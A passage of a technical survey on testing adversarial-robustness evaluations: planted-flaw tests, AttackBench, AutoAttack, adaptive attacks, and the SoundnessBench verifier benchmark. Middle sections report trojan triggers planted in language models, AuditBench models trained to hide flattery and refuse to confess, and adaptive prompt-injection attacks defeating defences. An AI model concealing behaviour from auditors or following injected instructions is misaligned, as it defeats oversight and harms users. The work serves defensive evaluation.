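The *inverted test* closes this loophole by swapping the detector's answers. The attack now has to find a picture that fools h and that the detector *does* reject, and the tester plants such a picture. No real attacker would want this, but an attack can only do it reliably if it uses the detector's output to guide its search. If the detector rejects 3% of altered pictures, the attack that ignores the detector would score about 0.03. An adequate attack has to pass both tests.

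For example, Yang and colleagues proposed a defence that looks for signs of manipulation in the classifier's earlier layers, and reported a robust accuracy of 99%. Their attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that it targeted only the classifier. The two scores add up to 0.89, which is roughly what one would expect if the attack fooled h about nine times in ten and chance decided whether the detector accepted the picture, although the planted examples differ between the tests. Zimmermann and colleagues then wrote a version of PGD that also makes the picture's features resemble those of an accepted picture. This version scored 0.99 and reduced the defence's robust accuracy to below 12%.

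### Thirteen published evaluations

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 peer-reviewed defences, using 512 CIFAR10 pictures. Eight of the defences had an ordinary linear readout and three had detectors. Each of the other two needed a new readout of its own type. One combined the votes of several readouts, and the other assigned each picture to the nearest of several fixed points. The original attack failed the test for 11 of the 13 defences.

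The lowest score Zimmermann and colleagues describe, 0.04, was for the attack on Sarkar and colleagues' defence. The attack found an adversarial example for only about 20 of the 512 pictures, although every picture had one. The score didn't reveal the cause, so they had to read the code to discover that the batch normalization layers, which rescale signals inside the network, were still adjusting during the attack. With those layers frozen and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the attack scored 1.0. On the real defence, the same changes lowered robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

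The figure of 11 out of 13, or 85%, is an estimate of how often the test catches an evaluation that is wrong, not of how many published evaluations are bad. Other researchers had already broken 11 of the defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two, so all 13 original evaluations were too optimistic. With only 13 cases, the estimate is rough, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 98%.

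### Why a pass is not enough

The test missed two bad evaluations. One, described in the first section, gave the attack the classifier's own predictions instead of the correct labels. This bug has no effect in the test because the tester discards any picture for which the readout isn't perfect, so the binarized classifier's predictions on the unaltered pictures always match the correct labels. Zimmermann and colleagues compare this to an integration bug in software, where a part works by itself but other code calls it wrongly.

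The other bad evaluation, of a defence by Zhang and Wang, passed because the test was too easy. Random guessing alone fooled the defence on more than three-quarters of the pictures (an R-ASR above 0.75), even with 9,999 inner points, ten times the usual number, so the pass should not have convinced anybody. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that many more inner points would make the test hard enough.

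After running the original attacks, Zimmermann and colleagues tested 13 improved attacks that had since broken the defences. Nine passed the test, but four failed it even though they had broken the defence. Two of the four came from the AutoAttack suite, and nobody had adapted them to the defence. The designers of the third had said it could be stronger. The fourth, on a defence by Shan and colleagues, may also leave room for a better attack.

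If an attack misses examples planted in a near copy of the defence, its failure to find adversarial examples in the defence itself is no reason to think none exist. Its successes still count, so an attack that brings robust accuracy down to 5% has broken the defence whatever its test score, though the true figure could be lower. The planted examples in these four cases may have been harder to find than natural ones, and nobody can rule that out without knowing the defences' true robust accuracy.

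Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for relying on an attack's failure to find adversarial examples. The test replaces the readout, the classes and the code that supplies the labels, so it can't detect faults in those parts. It also doesn't show whether the attack can find adversarial examples that are harder to reach than the planted ones. An equivalent readout may be impossible to build for some classifiers, such as those that compare how likely a picture is under several generative models. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore advise designers of new defences to develop their own planted tests, fitted to the claims they make.

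### How many flaws to plant

Finding every planted flaw is stronger evidence of a low miss rate when more flaws were planted. If an attack misses a share m of flaws of a certain kind, and the flaws are independent, the chance that it finds all n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 5% and 59 flaws, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, and with a higher miss rate it is lower still. A tester who plants 59 flaws and sees no misses can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. This requires at least 59 flaws, because with 58 the chance is 5.1%.

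| Planted flaws, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 512 | 0.6% |

The limit is roughly 3/n. With a single miss, the tester needs 93 flaws instead of 59 to keep the limit at 5%. The tester also has to choose the number of flaws in advance, because someone who keeps planting them until the results look good enough will get a limit that is too low.

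The calculation depends on the flaws being independent, and often they aren't. All 512 pictures in a binarization test go through the same feature extractor, so the attack will probably fail on most of them if the extractor distorts the gradient and succeed on most of them otherwise. Finding all 512 flaws therefore supports a miss rate below 0.6% only for flaws planted in that defence. For a claim about planted flaws in new defences generally, each defence counts roughly once, so the 59 passes would have to come from 59 different defences, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues had 13.

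Repeated runs against one target have the same limitation, but they do measure how consistently an attacker finds a flaw. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs in which language models tried to break into the same vulnerable computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite, which the study recommends as the most reliable choice, fully exploited it in 85% of its runs. A tester who ran it only once could have recorded a miss for a flaw that it usually finds. If the runs are independent, at least one of two runs would find the flaw about 98% of the time. But Gemini Flash-Lite never reused stolen passwords on other services, so it might miss attacks that depend on this however often it runs. Some of the 400 runs also recorded misses because the control program didn't retry when the service providing Claude was overloaded, which made Claude look less capable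 than it was.

### Language models with planted weaknesses

Testers have planted weaknesses in language models too, usually by training them further. In a 2023 competition, organisers trained models to produce 100 harmful strings, such as a command that damages a computer, in response to secret trigger phrases. Each string had ten triggers, so every model contained 1,000 planted flaws. Competitors received all the strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

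*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes two scores for the competition entries, each from 0 to 1. One measured whether the submitted triggers made the model produce the harmful string, and the winning team scored 0.987. The other, recall, measured how closely the submitted triggers resembled the planted ones, and the same team scored only 0.167. Sentences drawn at random from similar text have a recall between 0.14 and 0.17, because some words match by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) revisits the competition and likewise reports a best recall of about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for random sentences.

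The competitors' tools had found other phrases that nobody had planted but worked just as well. This is a success for testing robustness, since every such phrase makes the model fail, but a serious failure for showing that a model contains no hidden triggers, because the tools recovered almost nothing of what the organisers had hidden. It also shows how hard it is to plant a flaw that tests a search. When Maloyan and colleagues started from a planted trigger, their search could easily improve on it. The organisers tried to fix this for the final round, but better phrases still existed, although they took longer to find. The binarization test deals with the same problem by giving hundreds of inner points the label 0, which removes many of the easy alternatives, and the R-ASR shows how many are left.

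A larger collection of planted weaknesses is available for *auditing* tools, which look for unwanted behaviour that a model conceals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in the language model Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user or giving only positive feedback to researchers from one company. They trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in total. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations that show it, and the other two from invented documents that describe it. They then trained one model in each pair not to confess using a milder method, and the other using a stricter one. They also checked that every model still showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama did, so a tool that finds nothing in one of these models has missed the planted behaviour.

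An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of the runs. The most helpful additional tool, which has a second model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. A tool that alters the target's internal activity to make it more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

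The agent's success rate depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and received the milder training against confessing. On models that had learned it from conversations and received the stricter training, it succeeded in 22.2%. The plain-text tool reached 86.6% on the easier group, probably because continuing a document resembles those models' training. On the harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse. A tester who had used only the easier models would have reported a sensitivity far too high for the harder ones, even though the hidden behaviours were the same.

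Targets without the planted flaw are just as necessary. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) checked a tool that measures how often a model shows a given behaviour. They gave Claude models secret instructions to behave in ten odd ways and compared the scores with those of the same models without the instructions. The scores were clearly different for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the uninstructed model promoted itself about as much. Without reading them, one could have blamed the tool for missing a difference that didn't exist. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the same thing can happen in AuditBench, because Llama has oddities of its own and an agent that correctly reports one gets no credit.

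### Planted flaws and natural ones

Each of these results gives a miss rate for planted flaws, but people mostly want to know the miss rate for natural ones. In ordinary software, the two rates can differ widely. A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds altered inputs to other software until something crashes, and developers often test fuzzers on programs with planted bugs. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers for a total of more than 80 years of processor time. In 16 programs from a bug-finding competition, the fuzzers found 828 of the 978 planted bugs and none of the 50 known natural bugs.

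Bundt and colleagues think the location of the bugs may explain the difference. The usual planting program runs the software on a sample input, records which code runs, and adds bugs there. Planted bugs therefore tend to be on the main path that fuzzers already explore, while natural bugs survive in code that rarely runs. A simple comparison between part of the input and a fixed number also triggered many of the planted bugs, and some fuzzers are especially good at solving such comparisons. Newer planting methods made the bugs harder to find, but they were still much easier to find than natural ones. *FIXREVERTER* instead looks for places in a program that match the pattern of a real bug fix, then undoes the fix.

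Language models with planted behaviours can make a test too easy in a similar way. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, each trained on one narrow subject. The training had shifted the models' internal activity even on the first few words of unrelated text, and this trace revealed the subject. For example, when researchers amplified the trace in a model trained on false facts about baking, the model produced recipe-like text. An AI agent with access to the traces was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. A tool that reads internal activity could therefore score very well on planted behaviours and much worse on behaviours that a model picked up gradually from varied data. Mixing ordinary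 text into the training removed most of the trace, but sometimes also weakened the planted behaviour.

In ordinary software, several studies have found that tests that catch small planted errors also tend to catch real ones. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) checked whether this holds for neural networks. The study took real programming faults from four public collections, planted artificial faults in the corrected versions, and compared which test inputs exposed each. One of its measures, coupling strength, is how far the inputs that expose the planted fault also expose the real one. The other also counts the inputs that expose only the real fault. As a simplified example, if 100 inputs expose the planted fault, 400 expose the real one and 80 expose both, the coupling is 80/100, or 80%, but the overlap is only 80/420,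 or 19%. The coupling is high even though 320 of the 400 inputs that expose the real fault do not expose the planted one.

By both measures, faults that Ahmed and colleagues planted in the data or the program before training resembled real faults more closely than changes they made to a trained network. But each fault planted before training requires training the network again. An earlier study that Ahmed and colleagues cite reported that this takes about 150 times as long as changing a trained network.

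The binarization test works on a finished network and retrains only the readout, so it belongs with the methods that take less work but may be less realistic. The comparison is loose, because Ahmed and colleagues studied programming mistakes rather than adversarial examples. A more specific reason for doubt is that the planted example is random noise at the edge of the perturbation budget, whereas a natural adversarial example makes the network classify a frog as a lorry, and an attack could be better at finding one than the other.

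For 12 of the 13 defences, the attack that did better against the real defence also did better against the planted examples. The exception was the evaluation with the wrong labels, which already had a perfect score. Planted examples therefore seem good at showing which of two attacks is stronger. But if a defence's natural adversarial examples are still unknown, nobody can check whether an attack that misses 5% of the planted ones also misses about 5% of the natural ones.

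## Comparing attack tools with stronger attacks and with one another

Nobody knows the true robust accuracy of most published defences, so the best available reference is the lowest figure that any attack has produced. If one attack leaves a road-sign classifier with 60% robust accuracy and another leaves it with 35%, the first attack missed adversarial examples for at least 25% of the pictures. This comparison can show that an attack is too weak, but even an attack that matches the lowest figure may miss adversarial examples that no attack has found yet.

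### Scoring attacks against the best of all of them

People who design a new attack usually report that it beats older ones, but they test on different models, with different settings and amounts of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) runs every attack on the same models and counts its queries. A query is either a forward pass, which computes the classifier's answer, or a backward pass, which computes the gradient. Each attack gets 2,000 queries per picture, enough for 1,000 ordinary steps of PGD.

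AttackBench puts a wrapper around the model and doesn't change the attack's code. Once an attack has used up its queries, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but gets no new information. The wrapper also saves the best image the attack finds, so the silent-success bug can't distort the comparison.

Some attacks, such as PGD, search within a fixed budget, while others look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. AttackBench reduces both kinds to one number per picture, the smallest distance at which the attack succeeded. It runs each fixed-budget attack at up to ten budgets, doubling ε after a failure and halving it after a success until it has a range to narrow down. These runs share the 2,000 queries.

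The score, called *optimality*, compares each attack with an imaginary one, a\*, which takes the smallest distance that any tested attack found for each picture. Let ε₀ be the budget at which a\* has broken every picture, and ρ the model's accuracy without an attack. Plot the robust accuracy that attack a leaves at every budget from 0 to ε₀, and call the area under this curve Aₐ. A stronger attack pushes the curve down sooner and leaves a smaller area. The optimality of a on this model is

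ξ = (ρε₀ − Aₐ) / (ρε₀ − Aₐ\*).

An attack scores 1 if it matches a\* on every picture and 0 if it breaks nothing below ε₀. The ranking uses the average over all the models.

This invented example uses three attacks and five pictures that the model classifies correctly before any attack. Distances are in steps of pixel brightness.

| Attack | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Picture 5 | Area | Optimality |
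| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 5.4 | 0.76 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 5.2 | 0.82 |
| C | 9 | 10 | 4 | fails | 10 | 7.2 | 0.24 |
| Best of all (a\*) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4.6 | 1 |

The largest distance in the bottom row is 8, so ε₀ = 8. Since ρ = 1, the area is the average distance, with failures and distances above 8 counted as 8. A's area is (2 + 4 + 5 + 8 + 8)/5 = 5.4, so its optimality is (8 − 5.4)/(8 − 4.6) = 0.76.

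A test at a single budget could have made either A or B look stronger, depending on the budget. At a budget of 5, A breaks three pictures and B breaks two, but at 6, B breaks four and A still breaks three. At a budget of 8, A and B each miss one picture, so the robust accuracy measured with either one is 20%, although together they break all five. C is by far the weakest attack, but it found the closest adversarial example for picture 3.

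Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and from the attacks' original code. They ran all of them on five CIFAR10 models and 35 of them on four models for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. They report 815 experiments in total, but the runs they list add up to 650. On CIFAR10 with the usual per-pixel budget, two versions of AutoPGD scored highest, at 97.6% and 97.5%, and Foolbox's version of the BB attack scored lowest, at 32%. The Foolbox version broke only 42.9% of the pictures even with no limit on the perturbation, which suggests that it did not run properly. No attack reached 100%, so combining attacks still helps.

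Implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. When the budget limited the total change over all pixels, AutoPGD's original code scored 90.9% on CIFAR10 and the version in the ART library scored 26%. ART defaults to five random starts instead of one, which used up the queries before the attack could try smaller budgets. But on ImageNet with the per-pixel budget, the original code scored 39.1%, against 97% for the version in AdvLib, which uses a different loss by default. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), which presents the benchmark, warns against relying on off-the-shelf attack code without checking it.

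A low score in AttackBench means an attack does badly with its default settings and 2,000 queries. ART's extra starts might well help an evaluator who can run more queries. The ranking is a good guide to which attack to try first, but a defence that withstands the top-ranked attack for 2,000 queries still needs a longer test.

### AutoAttack as a standard test

PGD requires the user to choose a step size and a loss, and a bad choice makes the defence look stronger than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack to avoid these choices. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

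Two of the four are versions of AutoPGD. It starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check improved the loss, or if the best result has stalled, it halves the step size and goes back to the best picture so far. One version uses cross-entropy and the other uses the DLR loss, which Croce and Hein designed to withstand classifiers with extreme scores. For a picture whose correct class y has the raw score z_y, the basic form is

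DLR = −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

The attack tries to raise DLR, which becomes positive when a wrong class scores highest. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 4 and 1, DLR is −6/9, or −0.67. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves DLR at −0.67 but makes the cross-entropy gradient zero. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

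The other two are FAB, the smallest-change attack from the previous section, and Square, a black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps those that help. The table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, of four CIFAR10 defences under each attack in Croce and Hein's tests.

| Defence | Originally reported | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoPGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
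| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Kim and Wang | 57.23 | 56.64 | 35.93 | 35.41 | 61.30 | 34.22 |
| K-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

The choice of gradient attack hardly matters for Mądry and colleagues' network. The defence by Pang and colleagues is as sensitive to the choice of loss as defensive distillation was. Against k-winners-take-all, FAB broke no extra images, and Square, which needs no gradient, did best. Across all the models, the DLR version was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best single attack, while each of the other three was at least 59 points behind on some model.

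Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models. For 48 of them, it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. On the remaining model, it came within 0.03 points of an attack that had used 180 restarts and far more computation. AutoAttack was easy to adopt because it had this record, needed moderate computation and required no tuning. RobustBench made it the standard test for its leaderboard.

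Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. Since September 2021 the program has warned users when the standard version may be unsuitable, for instance because the classifier's output varies from run to run or its gradient is zero. For randomised classifiers, Croce and Hein used a modified version that averages 20 gradients at each step. They left out FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the border between two classes that a small random variation can make them fail.

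AutoAttack remains the usual reference for image classifiers, though the computation it requires has drawn complaints. *Efficient robustness evaluation via constraint relaxation* describes it as a standardised method whose demands limit its use, and proposes a less demanding search that may temporarily exceed the perturbation budget. *Less is more* removes AutoAttack's components one at a time to find out which matter. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) points out that RobustBench lists both the AutoAttack result and the best known result for each of more than 120 defences. RobustBench includes the best known result because other attacks sometimes do better than AutoAttack.

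### What a fixed battery misses

Once everyone uses the same test, designers can end up with defences that withstand that test but few other attacks. Classifiers that mask their gradients are an extreme case. Their designers estimate that simple random ensembles of these classifiers come close to the best AutoAttack scores on CIFAR10 and ImageNet, but an adaptive attack leaves the ensembles with almost no robust accuracy.

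An attack described as adaptive can also be inadequate. In 2017 almost no papers on defences included an adaptive attack, but by 2020 nearly all of them did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether the results had become reliable. They selected 13 defences from three leading machine learning conferences to cover a range of ideas, and substantially lowered the robust accuracy of every one. They contacted the designers of all 13, and every team acknowledged that the attacks worked except one that didn't respond.

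Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. In other cases, the designers had chosen a loss that didn't track whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect search would have ended on an image the classifier still got right. No single strategy would have broken all 13 defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because somebody has to work out what each defence depends on.

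Research on language models then repeated much of this history. Nasr and colleagues found that designers mostly tested their defences on fixed lists of known attack prompts, or with general-purpose attacks given little computation. The 12 defences they examined cover four approaches: special prompts, training on known attacks, filters, and checks that rely on a secret the attacker doesn't know. They used each defence's original benchmark where they could, picked the attack they thought most likely to work, and gave it plenty of computation.

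Two of the prompting defences had an ASR as low as 1% on a benchmark's fixed attacks and above 95% under adaptive attack. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the ASR rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks reached an ASR of at least 71% against each of the four filters. Knowledge of the defence can also make an attack more successful. Against MELON, the ASR was 76% for an attack designed with no information about the defence and 95% for one designed with exact knowledge of how it worked.

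Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. An automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while at least one participant succeeded in every case. An evaluator who relied on the automated search alone would have missed almost a third of the known failures. This comparison is between one program and the combined efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person is a better attacker than the program. The results also don't provide a ranking of the 12 defences, which faced different benchmarks and attacks.

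### Faults in the evaluation code

DeepSec, presented at a leading security conference in 2019, was a platform for comparing attacks and defences. Its developers rewrote 16 attacks and 13 defences to work in one system, and concluded that all the defences were more or less effective. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, checked four of the attacks and one of the defences and found a significant flaw in each.

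For example, DeepSec reported that the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single large step, succeeded on 30.4% of handwritten digits. Carlini's version succeeded on 66% against the same model. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because DeepSec's version averaged 32.7% over 16 runs with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, and 66% is almost five standard deviations above that average. DeepSec's PGD reached 82.4% where earlier work had reported 100%. In one of DeepSec's tables, an attacker did worse with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, which is impossible if the attack works properly.

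DeepSec also averaged the results of different attacks. A defence that stops nine attacks completely but always fails against the tenth would score 90% on average, yet its robust accuracy is 0% because an attacker would use the tenth. The most serious problem was that DeepSec generated its adversarial examples on an undefended model and then tried them on the defended ones. This tested only whether existing attacks carry over to a new defence, not whether the defence can withstand an attack aimed at it.

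Carlini raised this last point on the project's GitHub page, in *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019). DeepSec's developer replied that the paper had openly assumed an attacker who knows the model but not the defence. The developer added that adaptive attacks depend on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given one is the best. That is a good reason to call the measured robustness an upper limit, but not to leave out adaptive attacks. Carlini answered that the paper should then have repeated the assumption wherever it drew general conclusions, because a conference speaker had already cited the paper as evidence that defences work against white-box attacks.

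The published figures for SABRE, a defence that cleans up pictures before classifying them, should have raised suspicion. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, points to a reported accuracy of more than 60% on handwritten digits when the attacker may change every pixel by half the brightness scale. At that budget, the grey-rectangle attack described earlier limits any classifier of ten digits to 10% accuracy. SABRE also appeared to be more accurate under attack (94%) than without one (83%). Its designers explained that the defence removes noise. Carlini replied that leaving the picture unchanged would then be a stronger attack than the one they had used.

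The cause was a single line of code in the evaluation, which applied BPDA, the gradient approximation described earlier, to a component that didn't need it. When Carlini removed that line, robust accuracy fell to 0%. SABRE's designers said their released code was incomplete and added a rounding step that their paper hadn't mentioned. The evaluation of this second version failed to apply BPDA where it was needed. After another one-line change, Carlini (2024) measured a robust accuracy below that of the baseline. The designers then supplied a third version with much larger changes, and Carlini reduced its robust accuracy to 0% by disabling one line during the attack.

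The first version would have passed a check for whether the evaluators had used BPDA, and the second would have failed it, although both evaluations were wrong. The designers said they had left the extra component out of the paper for lack of space and because it wasn't fundamental to the method. Carlini objected that a component is essential if the defence fails without it. This account of the exchange is Carlini's, but the code changes are public and anyone can rerun them. They also show that a robustness result applies only to the version of the code that was tested, so each new version needs a new attack.

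### When attacks fail together

The main weakness of comparing attacks is that they can agree and all be wrong. For example, Kim and Wang reported a robust accuracy of 57.23% for their defence in the table above. AutoPGD with cross-entropy gave nearly the same figure, 56.64%, and Square, a black-box attack that works quite differently, gave 61.30%. Square also did worse than the white-box attack, as it should, so the defence would have passed the usual check for gradient masking. An evaluator with only these three results could easily have concluded that the true figure was close to 57%, when it was at most 34.22%.

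A second attack adds much less when it shares a weakness with the first. Suppose two attacks each miss 20% of the pictures that an attacker could break. If their misses are independent, only 4% of these pictures escape both attacks. But if a shared weakness, such as a distorted gradient, makes both attacks fail on the same 15% of the pictures, and their other misses are independent, about 15.3% escape both. Adding more attacks with the same weakness can't bring this below 15%.

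AttackBench's 102 implementations therefore shouldn't count as 102 independent tests, because they are versions of 20 attacks that all use gradients. The optimality score can't reveal a weakness they share, because its reference comes from the same attacks. Suppose someone adds a fourth attack to the worked example, and it finds adversarial examples at distances of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2. ε₀ drops to 2, and the scores of A, B and C fall from 0.76, 0.82 and 0.24 to zero, though the three attacks haven't changed.

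The best protection is to choose attacks that are likely to fail for different reasons. AutoAttack does this by combining two losses, a search for the smallest change that fools the model, and a search without gradients, but its designers could only prepare for the kinds of failure they knew about. For instance, AutoAttack left the k-winners-take-all defense with 18.50% accuracy, while the attack that Pintor and colleagues had repaired by hand left it with 9% in their own test of 100 images.

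A proof can set an upper limit on an attack tool's error. For one classifier of handwritten digits, AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy of 93.96%, and Croce and Hein note that a verifier had established a lower bound of 93.32%. If the verifier is sound, AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the pictures, even if its four attacks share weaknesses.

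## Testing whether a verifier's guarantees are correct

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition for neural network verifiers. One of its 2023 tests used vision transformers, which are image classifiers built from the same kind of layers as language models. The verifier Marabou reported a proof for 100% of the cases, and no other entrant found a counterexample to contradict it. As Zhou, Shen and colleagues recount in *SoundnessBench* (2024), Marabou's result later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how it used an external solver.

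### What a verifier has to prove

Let x₀ be a picture with correct class y, and let f_i(x) be the score the classifier gives class i for picture x. The verifier has to prove that

f_y(x) − f_i(x) > 0 for every wrong class i and every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε.

The smallest of these differences is the *margin*. There are too many pictures to try one by one, so most verifiers calculate the range of values each neuron can take, layer by layer, and end with a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is above zero, the property holds. If it isn't, the bound may be too loose, so the verifier splits the problem into smaller parts and calculates again, a method called *branch and bound*.

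A toy network has one input x between 0 and 2, two neurons a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 1), and a margin of a − b + 0.5. Since a is at least 0 and b is at most 1, the lower bound on the margin is −0.5, which is inconclusive. Splitting the input range at 1 completes the proof. Between 0 and 1, b is always 0, so the margin is at least 0.5. Between 1 and 2, a is at least 1 and b is at most 1, so the margin is also at least 0.5.

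The method is sound, but a program can still implement it incorrectly. If the margin were a − b − 0.2, x = 0 would be a counterexample with a margin of −0.2. A program with a bug that drops the part between 0 and 1 would split the rest at 1.5, find a lower bound of 0.3 in both halves, and report a proof. A bug like this also makes the verifier look better, because it finishes sooner and proves more.

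### Hiding counterexamples from attacks

A known counterexample immediately shows that a proof is false, but hard problems rarely come with one. SoundnessBench, by Zhou and colleagues, therefore plants counterexamples in its problems. Many verifiers first run a quick attack such as PGD and stop if it succeeds, so an easily found counterexample would never test the part of the program that constructs proofs. For this reason, SoundnessBench needs counterexamples that even strong attacks miss, unlike the binarization test, which needs ones that a good attack can find.

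Zhou and colleagues build and use each test network as follows:

1. Generate 20 random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers each, and assign each one of two classes at random. Ten inputs will have a planted counterexample. The other ten won't, so that developers can't assume every input is vulnerable.
2. Place each planted counterexample near the edge of the ε-ball by changing every number by 98% to 100% of ε.
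3. Train the network to misclassify the planted counterexamples and to resist attacks everywhere else.
4. Attack the trained network with PGD, using 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack. Drop any planted case in which an attack finds a counterexample.
5. Give the verifier 100 seconds per input. If it answers "verified" for an input with a hidden counterexample, it is wrong.

The two aims in step 3 conflict, because a network that resists attacks around x₀ tends to classify the planted point correctly too. The first part of the solution is a *margin loss*. For each planted counterexample, the loss is

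max(0, s_correct − s_wrong + λ), with λ = 0.01,

where the two s are the scores of the correct class and the planted wrong class. If these are 2.00 and 1.50, the loss is 0.51, and training raises the wrong score relative to the correct one. Once the wrong class leads by 0.01, the loss is zero and the pressure stops. Cross-entropy would keep widening the lead, which makes the counterexample easier to find. In tests on four network settings, at most 1.2 of the 10 planted counterexamples stayed hidden on average without the margin loss, compared with 5.8 to 10 with it.

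The second part is adversarial training, in which PGD searches for failures and the network learns to classify them correctly. Learning from the latest failure often undid what the network had learned from earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep a sliding window of the last 300 perturbations for each input and train on all of them. With a window of 1 or 10, no counterexample stayed hidden in any of the four settings.

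The benchmark has 26 networks, 206 planted counterexamples and 260 inputs without one. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the planted counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 away from a correctly classified input, although ε was 0.5 for one network and 0.2 for the other. The attacks miss them because the misclassified regions are so small.

### False proofs in three verifiers

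The table shows how often three verifiers returned "verified" for an input with a hidden counterexample. Where there are two figures, the first is for splitting the problem by neuron and the second for splitting the input.

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooling, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Pooling, ε = 0.5, 25 inputs | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
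| Pooling, ε = 0.5, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Tanh, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| All others | 156 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Total | 206 | 10 / 7 | 10 / 4 | 29 |

Zhou and colleagues report these results as percentages, which obscure how much the amount of evidence varies. The "100%" for the first pooling network is based on a single counterexample. A fourth pooling network shows 0% for every verifier, but none of its planted counterexamples stayed hidden, so it did not test the verifiers.

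Two other programs, PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou, gave no false proofs on the 186 counterexamples in networks they support. But a verifier that never proves anything would also give no false proofs. On the pooling networks, neither program proved anything, even for the inputs without planted counterexamples, so the lack of false proofs there is no evidence that they handle pooling correctly.

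The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both verifiers use to calculate bounds. The bug affected average-pooling layers, which slide a window across their input and replace the values inside with their average. The *kernel size* is the width of the window, and the *stride* is how far it moves each time. The library calculated bounds as if the two were always equal, so when they differed, it produced wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers used the test cases to fix the bug, and both verifiers now include the fix. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how it interacts with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, but nobody has found the exact cause.

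Comparing α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT would not have revealed the pooling bug, because both would often have given the same wrong answer. Even the planted counterexamples revealed it in only some networks. A tester who had used only the third pooling network, with its ten hidden counterexamples, would have missed the bug.

### How large a bug SoundnessBench can find

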